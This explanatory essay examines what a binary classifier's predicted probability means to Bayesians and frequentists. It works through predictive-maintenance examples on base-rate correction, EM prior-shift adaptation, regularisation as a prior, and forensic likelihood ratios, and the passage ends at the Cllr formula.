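# What a classifier's yes-no prediction about the future means to Bayesians and to frequentists

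## What does a yes-no classifier report, and why do Bayesians and frequentists read it differently?

A binary classifier is a rule, learned from past cases, that uses the features of a new case to produce an answer or a number for a yes-no question. Banks use such rules to judge whether a borrower will default, hospitals to judge whether a patient will survive five years, and factories to judge whether a machine is about to break down. The number usually lies between 0 and 1, and most users call it a probability. Statisticians disagree about what that means. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, while frequentists treat it as the share of cases in which something happens over a long run. The two schools can often compute the same figures without resolving this disagreement. That is harder with a classifier's number about the future, because the event will happen once or not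 at all, and because nobody specified a prior belief for the classifier to start from.

Suppose 5% of the machines in a fleet fail in any given 30 days. An engineer gathers past sensor readings from machines that failed within the next 30 days, adds an equal number from machines that did not, and trains a classifier on both sets. She feeds it today's readings from another machine, and it outputs 0.8. Whether she should stop the machine for repair depends on what the 0.8 means.

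### How a classifier arrives at a number

*A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (Jamshidi, Kim and Arif, 2025) compares the two main ways engineers forecast breakdowns. They estimate either how much working life a machine has left or the probability that it fails within a set window of time. A yes-no classifier estimates that probability. It is trained on a table of past cases, with one row per case, some columns of features, and a final column that records yes or no.

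Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, built such a table from the daily records that the storage company Backblaze publishes about its hard drives. Each row describes one drive on the first day of one quarter. The features are facts available that day, such as the drive's model, age, temperature and count of damaged sectors, and the last column shows whether the drive failed within the chosen window of 90 days or a year. The classifier predicts whether Backblaze will log a failure, which is not always the same as the drive breaking. Backblaze counts a drive as failed if it broke or if staff removed it because they judged it likely to break, and Amer and Long enter a drive that left service without a failure flag as a "no".

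The simplest way to get from features to a number is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant, to get a total z, which may be any number at all. It then squeezes z into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the weighted sum of the new machine's readings is z = 1.39, then e^(−z) is about 0.25 and p is 1/1.25, or 0.8. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (Dhande, Ma and colleagues, 2025) fits a model of this kind to six features of milling machines, including torque, rotational speed and tool wear. Amer and Long instead add the outputs of many small decision trees, then convert the total to p with the same formula.

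A training program uses past cases to set the weights. It gives each row a penalty, commonly the log loss, which for an output p is −log p if the answer turned out to be yes and −log(1 − p) if it turned out to be no. An output of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.22 if the machine fails and 1.61 if it does not, and an output of 0.99 for a machine that keeps running gets 4.61. The program adjusts the weights to make the total penalty small. If many rows have identical readings and a share q of those machines failed, the single output that minimises the group's total log loss is q. Training therefore moves the output towards a frequency, which is a decent reason for offering it as a probability, although that frequency is the one in the training rows.

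A *score* is the number a classifier outputs, before anyone assumes anything about its meaning. A *learned probability* is a score between 0 and 1 that someone offers as the probability of "yes". A score can be very good for ranking cases but mediocre as a probability. When Amer and Long ranked drives by the output of their best 90-day classifier, the riskiest tenth contained 64% of the drives that later failed. But when they added up the same outputs as probabilities, the total was 22% higher than the number of failures that occurred.

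The output is also a fixed function of the features. As *Progression to the mean* (2026), a paper on clinical prediction models, explains, two cases with the same features get the same number. Höltgen (2026) concludes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that the number is therefore not a property of the event. It depends on which measurements someone chose to represent the machine and which function they chose to apply to them. A classifier that also used the oil pressure might output 0.6 for the same machine on the same day, and the arithmetic would be correct in both cases.

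The engineer trains on equal numbers of failed and healthy machines, although only 5% of her machines fail, because a rule that never predicts a rare event can be highly accurate. In the data that Dhande and colleagues use, a rule that always answers "no failure" is right 96.7% of the time and misses all 66 failures among the 2,000 test machines. One common remedy is to discard healthy cases from the training data. *Breaking the Homogeneity Assumption* (Lazanas and Kampouropoulos, 2026) compares this remedy with four others on 10,000 simulated records with a failure rate of about 3.4%. The training portion holds roughly 240 failures and 6,800 healthy records, so balancing it this way means discarding all but about 240 of the healthy ones. This changes the *base rate*, the share of cases in a population in which the event happens. The engineer's base rate is 50% in her training table and 5%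 in her fleet.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule describes how a probability should change when new evidence comes in, and it is easiest to use with odds. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. The *prior* is the probability of the event before the evidence (here, the classifier's output) enters the account, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* measures the evidence: how many times more probable it is among cases where the event happens than among cases where it does not. The rule is then

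posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a medical example. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of 3/7, about 43%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 patients, 20 are sick, and 18 of them test positive; 80 are healthy, and 24 of them test positive. So 18 of the 42 positive results belong to sick patients, which is 3/7.

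Both schools accept this arithmetic because it follows from the definition of conditional probability and, in the head count, every quantity is a share of real people. The schools disagree about what can be used as the prior. A frequentist will accept a base rate. But if a doctor starts from odds of 1 to 1 because this patient looks unwell to her, a Bayesian will continue with the calculation, while a frequentist will say it is no longer justified because the doctor's hunch is not a frequency.

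The rule also shows why it matters that the engineer can't tell from her screen whether her 0.8 is a posterior or evidence. A posterior already includes a prior, so she could use it as it stands, but she would still have to multiply evidence into a prior of her own.

### Two readings of the same number

For a Bayesian, a probability is how confident someone is, given what that person knows. It can apply to a single event, including one that has already happened. *Interpretations of "probability"*, on the mathematics website Arbital, gives the example of a coin that has landed but is hidden under a hand. The coin is already settled, so "50%" describes the guesser's ignorance. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made such confidence measurable by tying it to betting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), he defined your probability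 for an event as the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.8 to the machine's failure would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it fails for 80 cents.

Prices like these have to be consistent with each other. Someone who values the ticket on failure at 80 cents and the ticket on survival at 30 cents will pay $1.10 for the pair. Exactly one of the tickets will pay a dollar, so the buyer loses 10 cents whether or not the machine fails. Bayesians use guaranteed losses like this to argue that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. They usually add that people should revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule when they learn something new.

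On this view the classifier's 0.8 is not quite a probability yet, because a probability has to be somebody's degree of belief. Höltgen remarks that a simple device could take measurements and act on probabilities without giving us any reason to think it has beliefs. The engineer may adopt 0.8 as her own degree of belief. She may also settle on a different number because she knows things the sensors do not record, such as that a bearing is squealing or that very few machines in the fleet fail.

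In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) explain that for a Bayesian, the probability of a class measures how plausible it is that a case belongs there, while for a frequentist it is by definition a long-run frequency, which has to be estimated from data. A frequentist can therefore read 0.8 as an estimate of the share of failures among machines with readings like these. A frequentist can also use 0.8 as a threshold, stop every machine that scores at least that much, and report how often stopping was right. But for a frequentist, 0.8 cannot be the probability that this machine fails in these 30 days. Richard von Mises, who gave the frequency view its strictest form, wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us".

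Some frequentists think it is too strict to say that a single future event has no probability. They suppose that each machine has its own probability of failing, fixed by the state of its bearings and the load on it. But nobody could observe this probability. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), a paper on what algorithmic risk scores mean, points out that outcomes alone cannot even show whether such probabilities lie between 0 and 1 or are always exactly 0 or 1. *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* disputes the whole frequentist approach, arguing that we learn nothing from a probability statement unless we learn what to expect in a single trial.

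Both camps are divided. Subjective Bayesians who follow de Finetti allow any coherent set of beliefs, whereas objective Bayesians hold that the evidence largely determines what a rational person should believe. Some frequentists define probability as the share of cases with a given outcome in an actual, finite group, and others as the limit that share would approach if the cases went on forever.

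Suppose the 30 days pass and the machine is still running. Neither the Bayesian nor the frequentist has to admit an error. For the Bayesian, 0.8 left room for this outcome, and for the frequentist, one machine is almost no evidence about a share. They agree that a single outcome cannot refute the number, but the Bayesian takes it as a degree of belief about this machine, while the frequentist takes it as a share of many machines.

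### What a shared meaning must do

A meaning that both schools could accept would have to meet certain conditions. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed three for any interpretation of probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts as its starting point. The interpretation should make the laws of probability true, there should be some way in principle to find out what the probabilities are, and they should be useful as a guide in life. The last two conditions apply to classifiers with little change, and the dispute over priors adds another.

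**The meaning must be checkable on data.** The engineer has, or can collect, a record of past scores and what happened afterwards, and some possible records ought to count against the proposed meaning. This requirement is hard for both Bayesians and frequentists to meet. No record can contradict a bare degree of belief, because the rules of coherence only govern how beliefs fit with one another. The limit of an endless sequence can't be checked this way either, since any finite run of results is compatible with any limit. The best-known candidate for a checkable meaning is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and the share of events that happen, so that about 80% of the machines given 0.8 do fail.

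**It must be usable in a decision about one case.** Many deployed systems never show anyone a yes or a no. They pass the predicted probability to a calculation of expected cost or to a threshold for action, as *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) notes. Dhande and colleagues supply plausible costs: $25,000 for an unforeseen failure, $5,000 for a scheduled repair that prevents one, and $500 for a needless intervention on a healthy machine. If p is the probability of failure, acting costs 5,000p + 500(1 − p) on average and waiting costs 25,000p, so acting is cheaper whenever p exceeds about 2.4%. At those costs, the engineer should intervene on her machine under almost any interpretation of its 0.8 score. She should even intervene on an average machine in a fleet where 5% fail. The interpretation starts to matter at lower scores. A machine that scores 0.1 needs intervention if 0.1 is its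 probability of failure, but may not if 0.1 means something else. A frequentist who declines to make probability statements about single machines still has to advise the engineer about hers.

**It must not depend on a prior that one side rejects.** Suppose someone explains the 0.8 as the posterior of a person who began at even odds. A frequentist will ask where the even odds came from, and so will a Bayesian who began with different odds. Objective Bayesians have rules for choosing a prior, but subjective Bayesians don't feel bound by them. A base rate is less open to this objection because both sides can inspect the count, though they may argue over which machines to include. The engineer has a base rate of 5% for her fleet, but she did not give it to the classifier, and half of the machines in its training table had failed.

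## Where is the prior in a classifier that was given none?

People who call a classifier "prior-free" may mean that its training put no prior on the weights, that nobody entered a base rate, or that nobody's opinion went into it. A classifier can fit one of these descriptions but not another. The claim about the base rate is the easiest to test, because every training table has a base rate, whether or not anyone considered it.

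### The base rate in the training table

Log loss, as explained above, pulls the output for machines with the same readings towards q, the share of them that failed in the training table. Squared loss, the other common penalty, does the same. It charges (1 − p)² if the machine fails and p² if it does not, so the average charge for the group is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the loss is minimized by setting p = q, which makes the first term zero. Richard and Lippmann (1991) proved this for both losses and any number of classes in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*. In practice, the outputs come close to q only if there is plenty of training data and the model is flexible enough to give each set of readings its own output.

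Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Any Reasonable Cost Function Can Be Used for a Posteriori Probability Approximation*, showed that for yes-no questions, a computable formula can also convert the output of a program trained with other losses into the posterior. For instance, a program that minimised the fourth power of the error would output about 0.61 for a group in which 80% of the machines failed, and cubing the odds of that output gives the odds that correspond to 80%.

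So the engineer's 0.8 approximates a posterior for a population with the same share of failures as her table. Suppose the table holds 1,000 failures and 1,000 healthy machines, and readings like today's occur in 4% of the failures and 1% of the healthy machines. Then 40 failures and 10 healthy machines have these readings, and 40 out of 50 is 0.8. In a fleet of 10,000 machines, of which 500 will fail, the same rates give 20 failures and 95 healthy machines with these readings, and 20 out of 115 is about 17%.

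The 0.8 is therefore the right posterior for someone who picks a row at random from the training table. The engineer balanced the table so that the failures would have enough influence on training. This made 50% the prior, although she never believed that half of all machines fail. Keeping all the healthy records and giving each failure more weight would have had the same result, because class weights act as class priors, as *Tutorial on Implied Posterior Probability for SVMs* (2019) explains.

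A classifier that outputs only "yes" or "no" also has a base rate in it. Nalbantov and Ivanov (2019), in *A Note on Posterior Probability Estimation for Classifiers*, repeatedly retrain such a classifier with different class weights until the case lies on the border between the two answers. At the border the posterior odds are 1, so the likelihood ratio must be the inverse of the weighted base-rate odds. The engineer's machine would reach the border when failures made up a fifth of the total weight, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. The borders from two different weightings may cross, and the method then gives a case at the crossing two different probabilities.

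### Replacing the base rate

Bayes' rule in odds form applies to the table and to the fleet:

reported odds = likelihood ratio × training base-rate odds

new odds = likelihood ratio × new base-rate odds

If the likelihood ratio is the same in both, dividing one line by the other removes it:

**new odds = reported odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ training base-rate odds)**

A score of 0.8 is odds of 4. The training base-rate odds are 1, and a base rate of 5% is odds of 1/19, so the corrected odds are 4 × (1/19) / 1 = 4/19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. The correction adds the same constant to every machine's log-odds, so, as *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) notes, it doesn't change their ranking. An engineer who only wants to know which ten machines to inspect first can skip the correction.

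She can't skip the correction if she uses costs to decide when to intervene. At the repair costs given earlier, intervention pays once the probability of failure passes about 2.4%. A machine that scores 0.1 looks well above that threshold, but its corrected probability is 0.6%, so she should leave it running. Intervention starts to pay at a score of about 0.32.

The correction assumes that only the base rate differs between the table and the fleet. Machines that fail must show the same mix of readings in both places, and so must machines that don't. This holds, at least for the period the table covers, if an engineer picks her training rows at random from the failures and at random from the healthy machines of the same fleet. The assumption can still be false, especially when the future differs from the past.

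Both schools can accept the 17% on this assumption. A frequentist reads it as a share of machines in the fleet, and a Bayesian who knows nothing else about the machine can take it as her degree of belief. If she has heard the bearing squeal, she can replace 1/19 with her own prior odds and use the same formula.

### When nobody knows the new base rate

The engineer has her 5% from the fleet's records. A factory that has just installed the same classifier may have plenty of readings and no failures on record. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate the base rate from the readings alone. Their procedure is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. Here the outcomes are missing. It runs as follows:

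1. Take the training base rate as a first guess.
2. Correct the score of every new case to the current guess, using the formula above.
3. Average the corrected probabilities and make that average the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops moving.

For example, a calibrated classifier trained on equal numbers of failed and healthy machines might output only 0.8 or 0.2. In its training data, 80% of the failures and 20% of the healthy machines score 0.8. In a fleet of 1,000 machines with a true base rate of 5%, about 230 should score 0.8 and 770 should score 0.2. The average score, 33.8%, replaces 50% as the estimate of the base rate. Correcting the scores for a base rate of 33.8% and averaging again gives 24.2%. Repeating this gives 18.6%, then 15.1%, and the estimates keep falling until they settle at 5%. The corrected probabilities are then 17.4% and 1.3%, which average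 5% over the fleet.

An older method calculates the base rate more directly. If π is the unknown base rate, the share of machines scoring 0.8 should be 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π). Setting this equal to 0.23 gives π = 5%. EM has the advantage with real classifiers, whose scores take many values, because it uses each score in full, while the older method reduces it to a yes or no. Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on 500 artificial cases of each class and applied them to test sets of 1,000. When the true base rate was 10%, EM's estimates averaged 14.7% and the older method's averaged 18.1%. The networks classified 93.6% of the cases correctly with the EM estimate, compared with 90.1% without correction and 94.0% with the true base rate.

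That result is good for yes-no decisions, but less good for someone who wants the probability. If the true base rate were 10% and the engineer used 14.7%, she would correct her 0.8 to 41%, when the right figure is 31%.

Chance also adds error to the estimated base rate. In the two-score example, the number of machines scoring 0.8 varies enough between fleets of 1,000 to move the estimate about two percentage points either way. A Bayesian can steady the estimate by putting a prior on the base rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) describes a version of this by Sulc and Matas. A frequentist will more readily accept the plain EM estimate, because it is the base rate that makes the observed readings most probable.

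Miscalibration does more damage. Suppose the two-score classifier is overconfident and outputs 0.9 and 0.1 instead of the correct 0.8 and 0.2. From the same 1,000 machines, EM now estimates a base rate of 16%, and the corrected probability for a high-scoring machine is 64%, when 17% of such machines fail. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the error for a classifier of this kind grows in proportion to the miscalibration and to the distance between the old and new base rates. It also proves that, given enough cases, EM finds the true base rate if the classifier is calibrated on the training population and its scores distinguish the classes. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), later work rarely mentions that the original method also needs a reasonably accurate classifier.

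Experiments support this. Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020), in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, retested EM on a large collection of texts and found that it improved the probabilities only when there were very few classes and the classifier was calibrated. Otherwise it tended to make them worse. A question about failure has only two classes, so the engineer mainly has to worry about calibration. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) recommends recalibrating the classifier before running EM, which requires labelled cases from the old population but not the new one.

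Saerens and Decaestecker (2022), in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*, list further weaknesses of their own method. It sometimes overshoots, and it can get stuck at an estimate that puts every case in one class, because a guess of 0% makes every corrected probability 0%, which makes the next guess 0% too. Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2022), in *Active learning and the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker algorithm*, found that EM failed to improve the probabilities when the training set had been assembled by an active-learning program, which chooses the cases for people to label. Such a program selects cases by their features, so the mix of features within each class of the training set no longer matches the population.

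Some classifiers have no training base rate to divide out. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) studies general-purpose models that assign probabilities to whatever options a user lists, without any training on the user's task. As a substitute for the training base rate, it uses the model's average prediction over a set of unlabelled cases, which it calls the implicit prior. For a calibrated model, this average would equal the base rate. The implicit prior came within about 3 percentage points of the true class shares on one set of user requests, but was 17 to 38 points off on a set of financial news judgements. Even there, running EM from the implicit prior cut the calibration error of Jev, a commercial model, by 2.7 points, although recalibration on labelled cases cut it far more.

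Saerens and colleagues mention an alternative to estimating the base rate, the min-max rule, which is to act as if the base rate were the least favourable one. At the engineer's repair costs, that is a base rate of 100%, with every machine about to fail. Under this rule she would therefore stop every machine, whatever its score, which few factories could afford.

### Penalties on the weights

Someone may concede the base rate and still insist that the classifier has no prior over its parameters, the weights that training sets. Plain logistic regression fits this description, since it simply takes the weights with the smallest total log loss. But programs commonly add a penalty for large weights, to keep the classifier from fitting accidents of the training table. This is called regularisation, and in its most familiar form the program minimises

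total log loss + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

where a larger λ holds the weights closer to zero. A Bayesian will recognise the expression. The total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed outcomes, given the weights. If her prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, then minus the logarithm of that prior is w²/(2s²) plus a constant. Adding the two gives minus the logarithm of the posterior, again up to a constant. So with λ = 1/(2s²), the penalised program picks exactly the weights that she would consider most probable.

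This lets us translate a software setting into an opinion about machines. With λ = 2, s is 0.5, and the prior puts 95% of its probability on weights between about −1 and 1. Someone who held this prior would be fairly sure that raising any one reading by one unit multiplies or divides the odds of failure by no more than about 2.7. The engineer may have left λ at the software's default and never considered whether she believes this. People often train neural networks without an explicit penalty, but they usually stop before the network fully fits the training data. Grefsrud and colleagues treat this early stopping, too, as a search for the most probable weights under a prior.

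To a Bayesian, removing the penalty doesn't remove the prior either. Suppose four out of five machines with certain readings failed, a plain frequency of 0.8. Grefsrud and colleagues show that this equals the Bayesian answer under Haldane's prior, which puts all its weight on failure shares of 0 and 1. If only one machine had been observed and it failed, this prior would give a probability of 1 that the next such machine will fail, which hardly anyone would believe. A prior that treats all shares from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives (failures + 1)/(machines + 2), which here is 5/7, or about 71%. With 400 failures among 500 machines, both answers round to 80%, so the choice of prior matters only when there are few cases.

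The match between penalties and priors has a limit. The penalised program uses only the most probable set of weights. A thorough Bayesian would average the predictions of all the plausible sets, so she could get a different number for the machine even if she agreed with the prior.

### Features and model classes

The strongest of the three claims, that no subjective input went into the classifier, is also the hardest to defend. Somebody decided which sensors to record and what form the rule could take. In a logistic regression with one weight for temperature, for example, the predicted odds of failure can only rise with temperature or only fall. If machines fail both when they are too cold and when they are too hot, the model can't fit that pattern, however much data it is trained on. A Bayesian would describe the choice of rule as a prior that gives the pattern zero probability, even though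 nobody wrote one down.

Richard and Lippmann tested how much the form of the rule matters. They trained three kinds of model on the same 8,000 artificial cases, each with a single input value, and compared the outputs with the true posterior, which they knew because they had generated the data. All three matched it well where cases were common. At extreme input values, where cases were rare, a standard neural network did best. The outputs of a polynomial model varied erratically there, and those of a network built from bell-shaped functions dropped to zero whatever the true posterior was.

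It need not do best elsewhere. Grefsrud and colleagues also used artificial data with known frequencies. Their neural networks came close to the true frequencies in the sparse outer region of one dataset, where those frequencies happened to follow the line along which the networks extrapolate, but missed them in the other dataset. Two Bayesian methods moved towards 0.5 in the outer regions, which reflects the lack of data better but was further from the truth in the dataset where the networks did well.

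### The frequentist reply

A frequentist can accept all of this algebra and deny that anyone has a prior. He can treat the penalty, the features and the form of the rule as parts of a procedure, and judge the procedure by how often and how badly it errs. The engineer can try several values of λ, score each one on past machines kept out of training, and use the value with the smallest loss. She can do this without believing that the weights follow a normal distribution.

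When the estimates come from five machines and the true share of failures is 80%, the plain frequency has an average squared error of 0.032, compared with 0.024 for the formula with the added 1 and 2. A frequentist may then prefer the second formula because its error is smaller, without any view about a prior on failure shares. But if the true share is 5%, the plain frequency has the smaller error, 0.010 against 0.021. Because the errors depend on the true share, the frequentist needs either test data to show which situation she is in or a rule that performs tolerably in all of them. A Bayesian will say that the purpose of a prior is to weigh those situations against each other.

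The reply is convincing when the engineer has many comparable machines to test on. She can then measure a procedure's error directly, and a prior that nobody believes does no harm if the predictions turn out well. The reply is much weaker for unusual machines. Grefsrud and colleagues point out that an average over a whole test set mostly reflects the well-populated regions, so outliers barely affect it. If her machine shows a combination of heat and vibration far from any seen in earlier machines, she has no error rate for cases like it, and the number on her screen depends largely on which kind of model she trained.

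## Can the classifier report strength of evidence and leave the prior to the user?

A learned probability includes a prior from the training table, but a designer can remove it by reporting only the likelihood ratio. The engineer's screen would then show a ratio of 4 instead of a probability of 0.8, and she would supply the prior. With the fleet's base rate of 5%, she gets 17%, as before. If she had already put the odds of failure at 1 to 3 because of a squealing bearing, she would get odds of 4 to 3, or 57%.

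A frequentist can interpret the 4 without considering anyone's beliefs, because it is the ratio of two measured shares. Readings like today's occurred in 4% of failures and 1% of healthy machines. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* computes the same kind of ratio for human firearms examiners. It divides the share of same-source pairs on which examiners reach a certain decision by the share of different-source pairs on which they reach it. The result does not depend on how many of the pairs came from the same source.

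The engineer can also treat the score as the evidence. Suppose she finds from past cases that 10% of failures and 4% of healthy machines scored about 0.8. Then a score of about 0.8 has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, regardless of the base rate in the training table or how badly the training went. Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, calls this kind of ratio score-based and calls a ratio for the measurements themselves feature-based. Score-based ratios are easier to obtain because each case supplies only one number, but they lose any information that the score left out.

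### One alarm, two answers

Szolovits (1999) argued for this proposal in *Detectors should be characterized by likelihood ratios, not posterior probabilities*, using the example of software that watches computers for intruders. Another researcher had shown a detector's report with the line "Certainty: 60", meaning that its designer expected 60% of such alarms to be real attacks. Szolovits objected that the designer could not know that percentage, because it depends on where people install the detector.

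His example is a detector that always goes off during an attack and goes off 1% of the time otherwise, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 100. It sounds on the computer of a student with a slow dial-up connection, where the prior odds are 10,000 to 1 against an attack. It also sounds on the computer of a university IT employee just after student hackers have announced that they will bring the system down, and there the odds are only 2 to 1 against. Szolovits counted what would happen in a million repetitions of each situation:

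| | Student on dial-up | IT employee after the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, all detected | 100 | 333,333 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 6,667 |
| Share of alarms that are attacks | about 1% | about 98% |

The ratio of 100 can be used for both computers, although no single "certainty" could be right for both. This assumes, as the base-rate correction did, that the detector works equally well in both places. That assumption could fail here, because hackers who have announced an attack on a system they know may try harder to hide from the detector than a stranger who stumbles on a student's computer. The ratio would then change along with the prior.

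### Combining two reports

Szolovits's other argument concerns a patient with a cough and chest pain. The radiologist reports an 80% probability of lung cancer and 20% of valley fever, a fungal infection. The laboratory reports 60% for lung cancer and 40% for tuberculosis. The doctor has no sensible way to merge these reports, because each includes a prior that she can't see, and the two priors evidently cover different diseases. If both specialists had stated their priors, she could divide them out to recover the likelihood ratios that Szolovits wanted them to report in the first place.

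A user can multiply the likelihood ratios from two classifiers if the reports are independent given the outcome. Suppose the engineer has one classifier for vibration and another for oil chemistry, and each reports a ratio of 4 for her machine. The product, 16, turns prior odds of 1/19 into 16/19, or a probability of 46%. Independence requires that, among machines that fail, a high vibration ratio doesn't make a high oil ratio any more likely, and the same must hold among machines that don't fail. If both classifiers get most of their information from one temperature sensor, the second report largely repeats the first, and the right answer is closer to 17%.

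Independence is rarely exact, but multiplying the ratios can still work tolerably. In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) built five small detectors of synthetic speech, each of which looks for one flaw, such as an over-smooth spectrum or a distorted phase. They compared ways of combining the detectors by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real speech flagged. Multiplying the five ratios gave 19.8%, compared with 22.2% for using only the largest ratio and 21.5% for a trained network that weighted the detectors.

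### Why forensic experts leave the prior to the court

Forensic scientists have gone furthest in putting the proposal into practice. A court may want to know whether the voice on a recording is the defendant's, and an expert may have software that compares the two. *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting* (2014) describes the court's task with an idealised rule, which is to convict if

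prior odds × likelihood ratio > cost of a false conviction ÷ cost of a false acquittal

The prior odds come from the other evidence in the case, which the speech expert may never have heard, and how serious each kind of error is is a matter for the law. That leaves the expert to report the likelihood ratio. Bozza, Taroni and Aitken argue for this strict separation in *In Defence of Subjectivity*. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* lists the Royal Statistical Society and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes among the bodies that advocate the likelihood-ratio framework.

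An expert who reported a posterior could mislead the court badly. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* describes a comparison with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 in a case where any of 100,000 guns might have fired the shot. The prior odds for each gun are about 1 to 100,000, so the posterior odds for the matching gun are only about 1 to 10. A witness who said that the matching gun almost certainly fired the shot would be assuming that far fewer guns could have fired it.

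The statistician I. J. Good argued that any measure of the strength of evidence must be a function of the likelihood ratio. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues restate his proof in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2018). Suppose the evidence has probability x if the prosecution is right and y if the defence is right, and that its value depends only on x and y. Adding the result of a coin toss to the evidence halves both probabilities, but the toss has nothing to do with the case, so the value must be the same for (x/2, y/2) as for (x, y). The same holds for any irrelevant event of any probability, so the value can depend only on the ratio x/y.

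Aitken and colleagues were answering the statisticians Lund and Iyer, who had objected that Bayesian theory is a guide to making one's own decisions and doesn't justify passing a ratio from an expert to someone else. Good's proof doesn't fully answer the objection, because it shows what form a measure of strength must take but x and y are still the expert's probabilities. A juror who doubts the laboratory may want a ratio closer to 1. A frequentist can answer such a juror more directly by testing the expert's ratios on cases where the truth is known.

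### The likelihood ratio of the likelihood ratio

Suppose the engineer's classifier reports correct ratios. One set of readings occurs in 4% of failures and 1% of healthy machines, and another occurs in 12% of failures and 3% of healthy machines. The classifier reports 4 for both, so a report of 4 occurs in 16% of failures and 4% of healthy machines, which is again a ratio of 4.

The general proof is the same addition. If every set of readings s that gets the report r satisfies

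P(s | failure) = r × P(s | healthy)

then adding up over all those readings gives

**P(report of r | failure) = r × P(report of r | healthy)**

van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, express this as "the LR of the LR is the LR" and use it to define what it means for a likelihood ratio to be calibrated. The equation always holds if we compute both sides from the model that produced the ratios, so a real test needs labelled cases that played no part in building the model. If reports of 4 turn out to be only twice as common among failures as among healthy machines, the classifier is exaggerating its evidence.

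The condition implies that the average ratio among healthy machines must be 1, because adding the right-hand side over all values of r gives that average and adding the left-hand side gives 1. So no more than one healthy machine in 100 can get a ratio of 100 or higher. If an engineer finds three in every 100 in a large enough sample, she knows that her ratios are wrong without examining a single failure.

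The condition is even more restrictive when the logarithms of the ratios follow a normal distribution. Let x be the natural logarithm of r, and let f(x) and h(x) be its densities among failures and healthy machines. The condition becomes f(x) = eˣ h(x). If h is normal with mean m and variance v, multiplying it by eˣ gives a normal curve with mean m + v and the same variance, scaled by e^(m + v/2). The area under f must be 1, so this factor must be 1 and m must equal −v/2. The mean among failures is then m + v = v/2.

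So the two distributions have the same variance, v, and their means are v/2 and −v/2, which means v alone determines how well the classifier separates the cases. If v is 4, the means are 2 and −2, and an engineer who flags every machine with a ratio above 1 will miss 16% of the failures and flag 16% of the healthy machines.

van Leeuwen and Brümmer turn this into a recipe for converting raw scores. Suppose the scores average 3 among failures and 1 among healthy machines, with a variance of 1 in each group. The slope is the difference between the means divided by the variance, here 2, and the line has to cross zero halfway between the means. The log ratio is therefore twice the score minus 4, so a raw score of 3 corresponds to a ratio of e², or about 7.4. On 25 sets of speaker comparisons the recipe did about as well as logistic regression, the usual method. They do not recommend it in general,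 since it is likely to fail when the scores are far from normal.

### Scoring a system for users with different priors

A system's error rate depends partly on its user. *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier* (2021) shows that if the user supplies the right prior and the ratios are perfectly calibrated, the share of wrong decisions is at most the smallest of the base rate, one minus the base rate, and the equal error rate. The classifier with v = 4 has an equal error rate of 16%, but in a fleet where 5% of machines fail, a user who wants the fewest errors will be wrong at most 5% of the time, the error rate she would get by always predicting "no failure".

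Costs matter as well. At the repair costs given earlier, intervention pays when the posterior odds of failure exceed 1/40. In the engineer's fleet, this happens when the ratio exceeds 0.475. In a factory where one machine in 1,000 fails, the ratio has to exceed about 25. A report of 4 therefore justifies a repair in her fleet and not in the other factory. A designer who wants to serve both needs a measure of quality that covers many thresholds. Speaker-recognition researchers use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

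Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/r) over failures + average of log₂(1 + r) over healthy machines]

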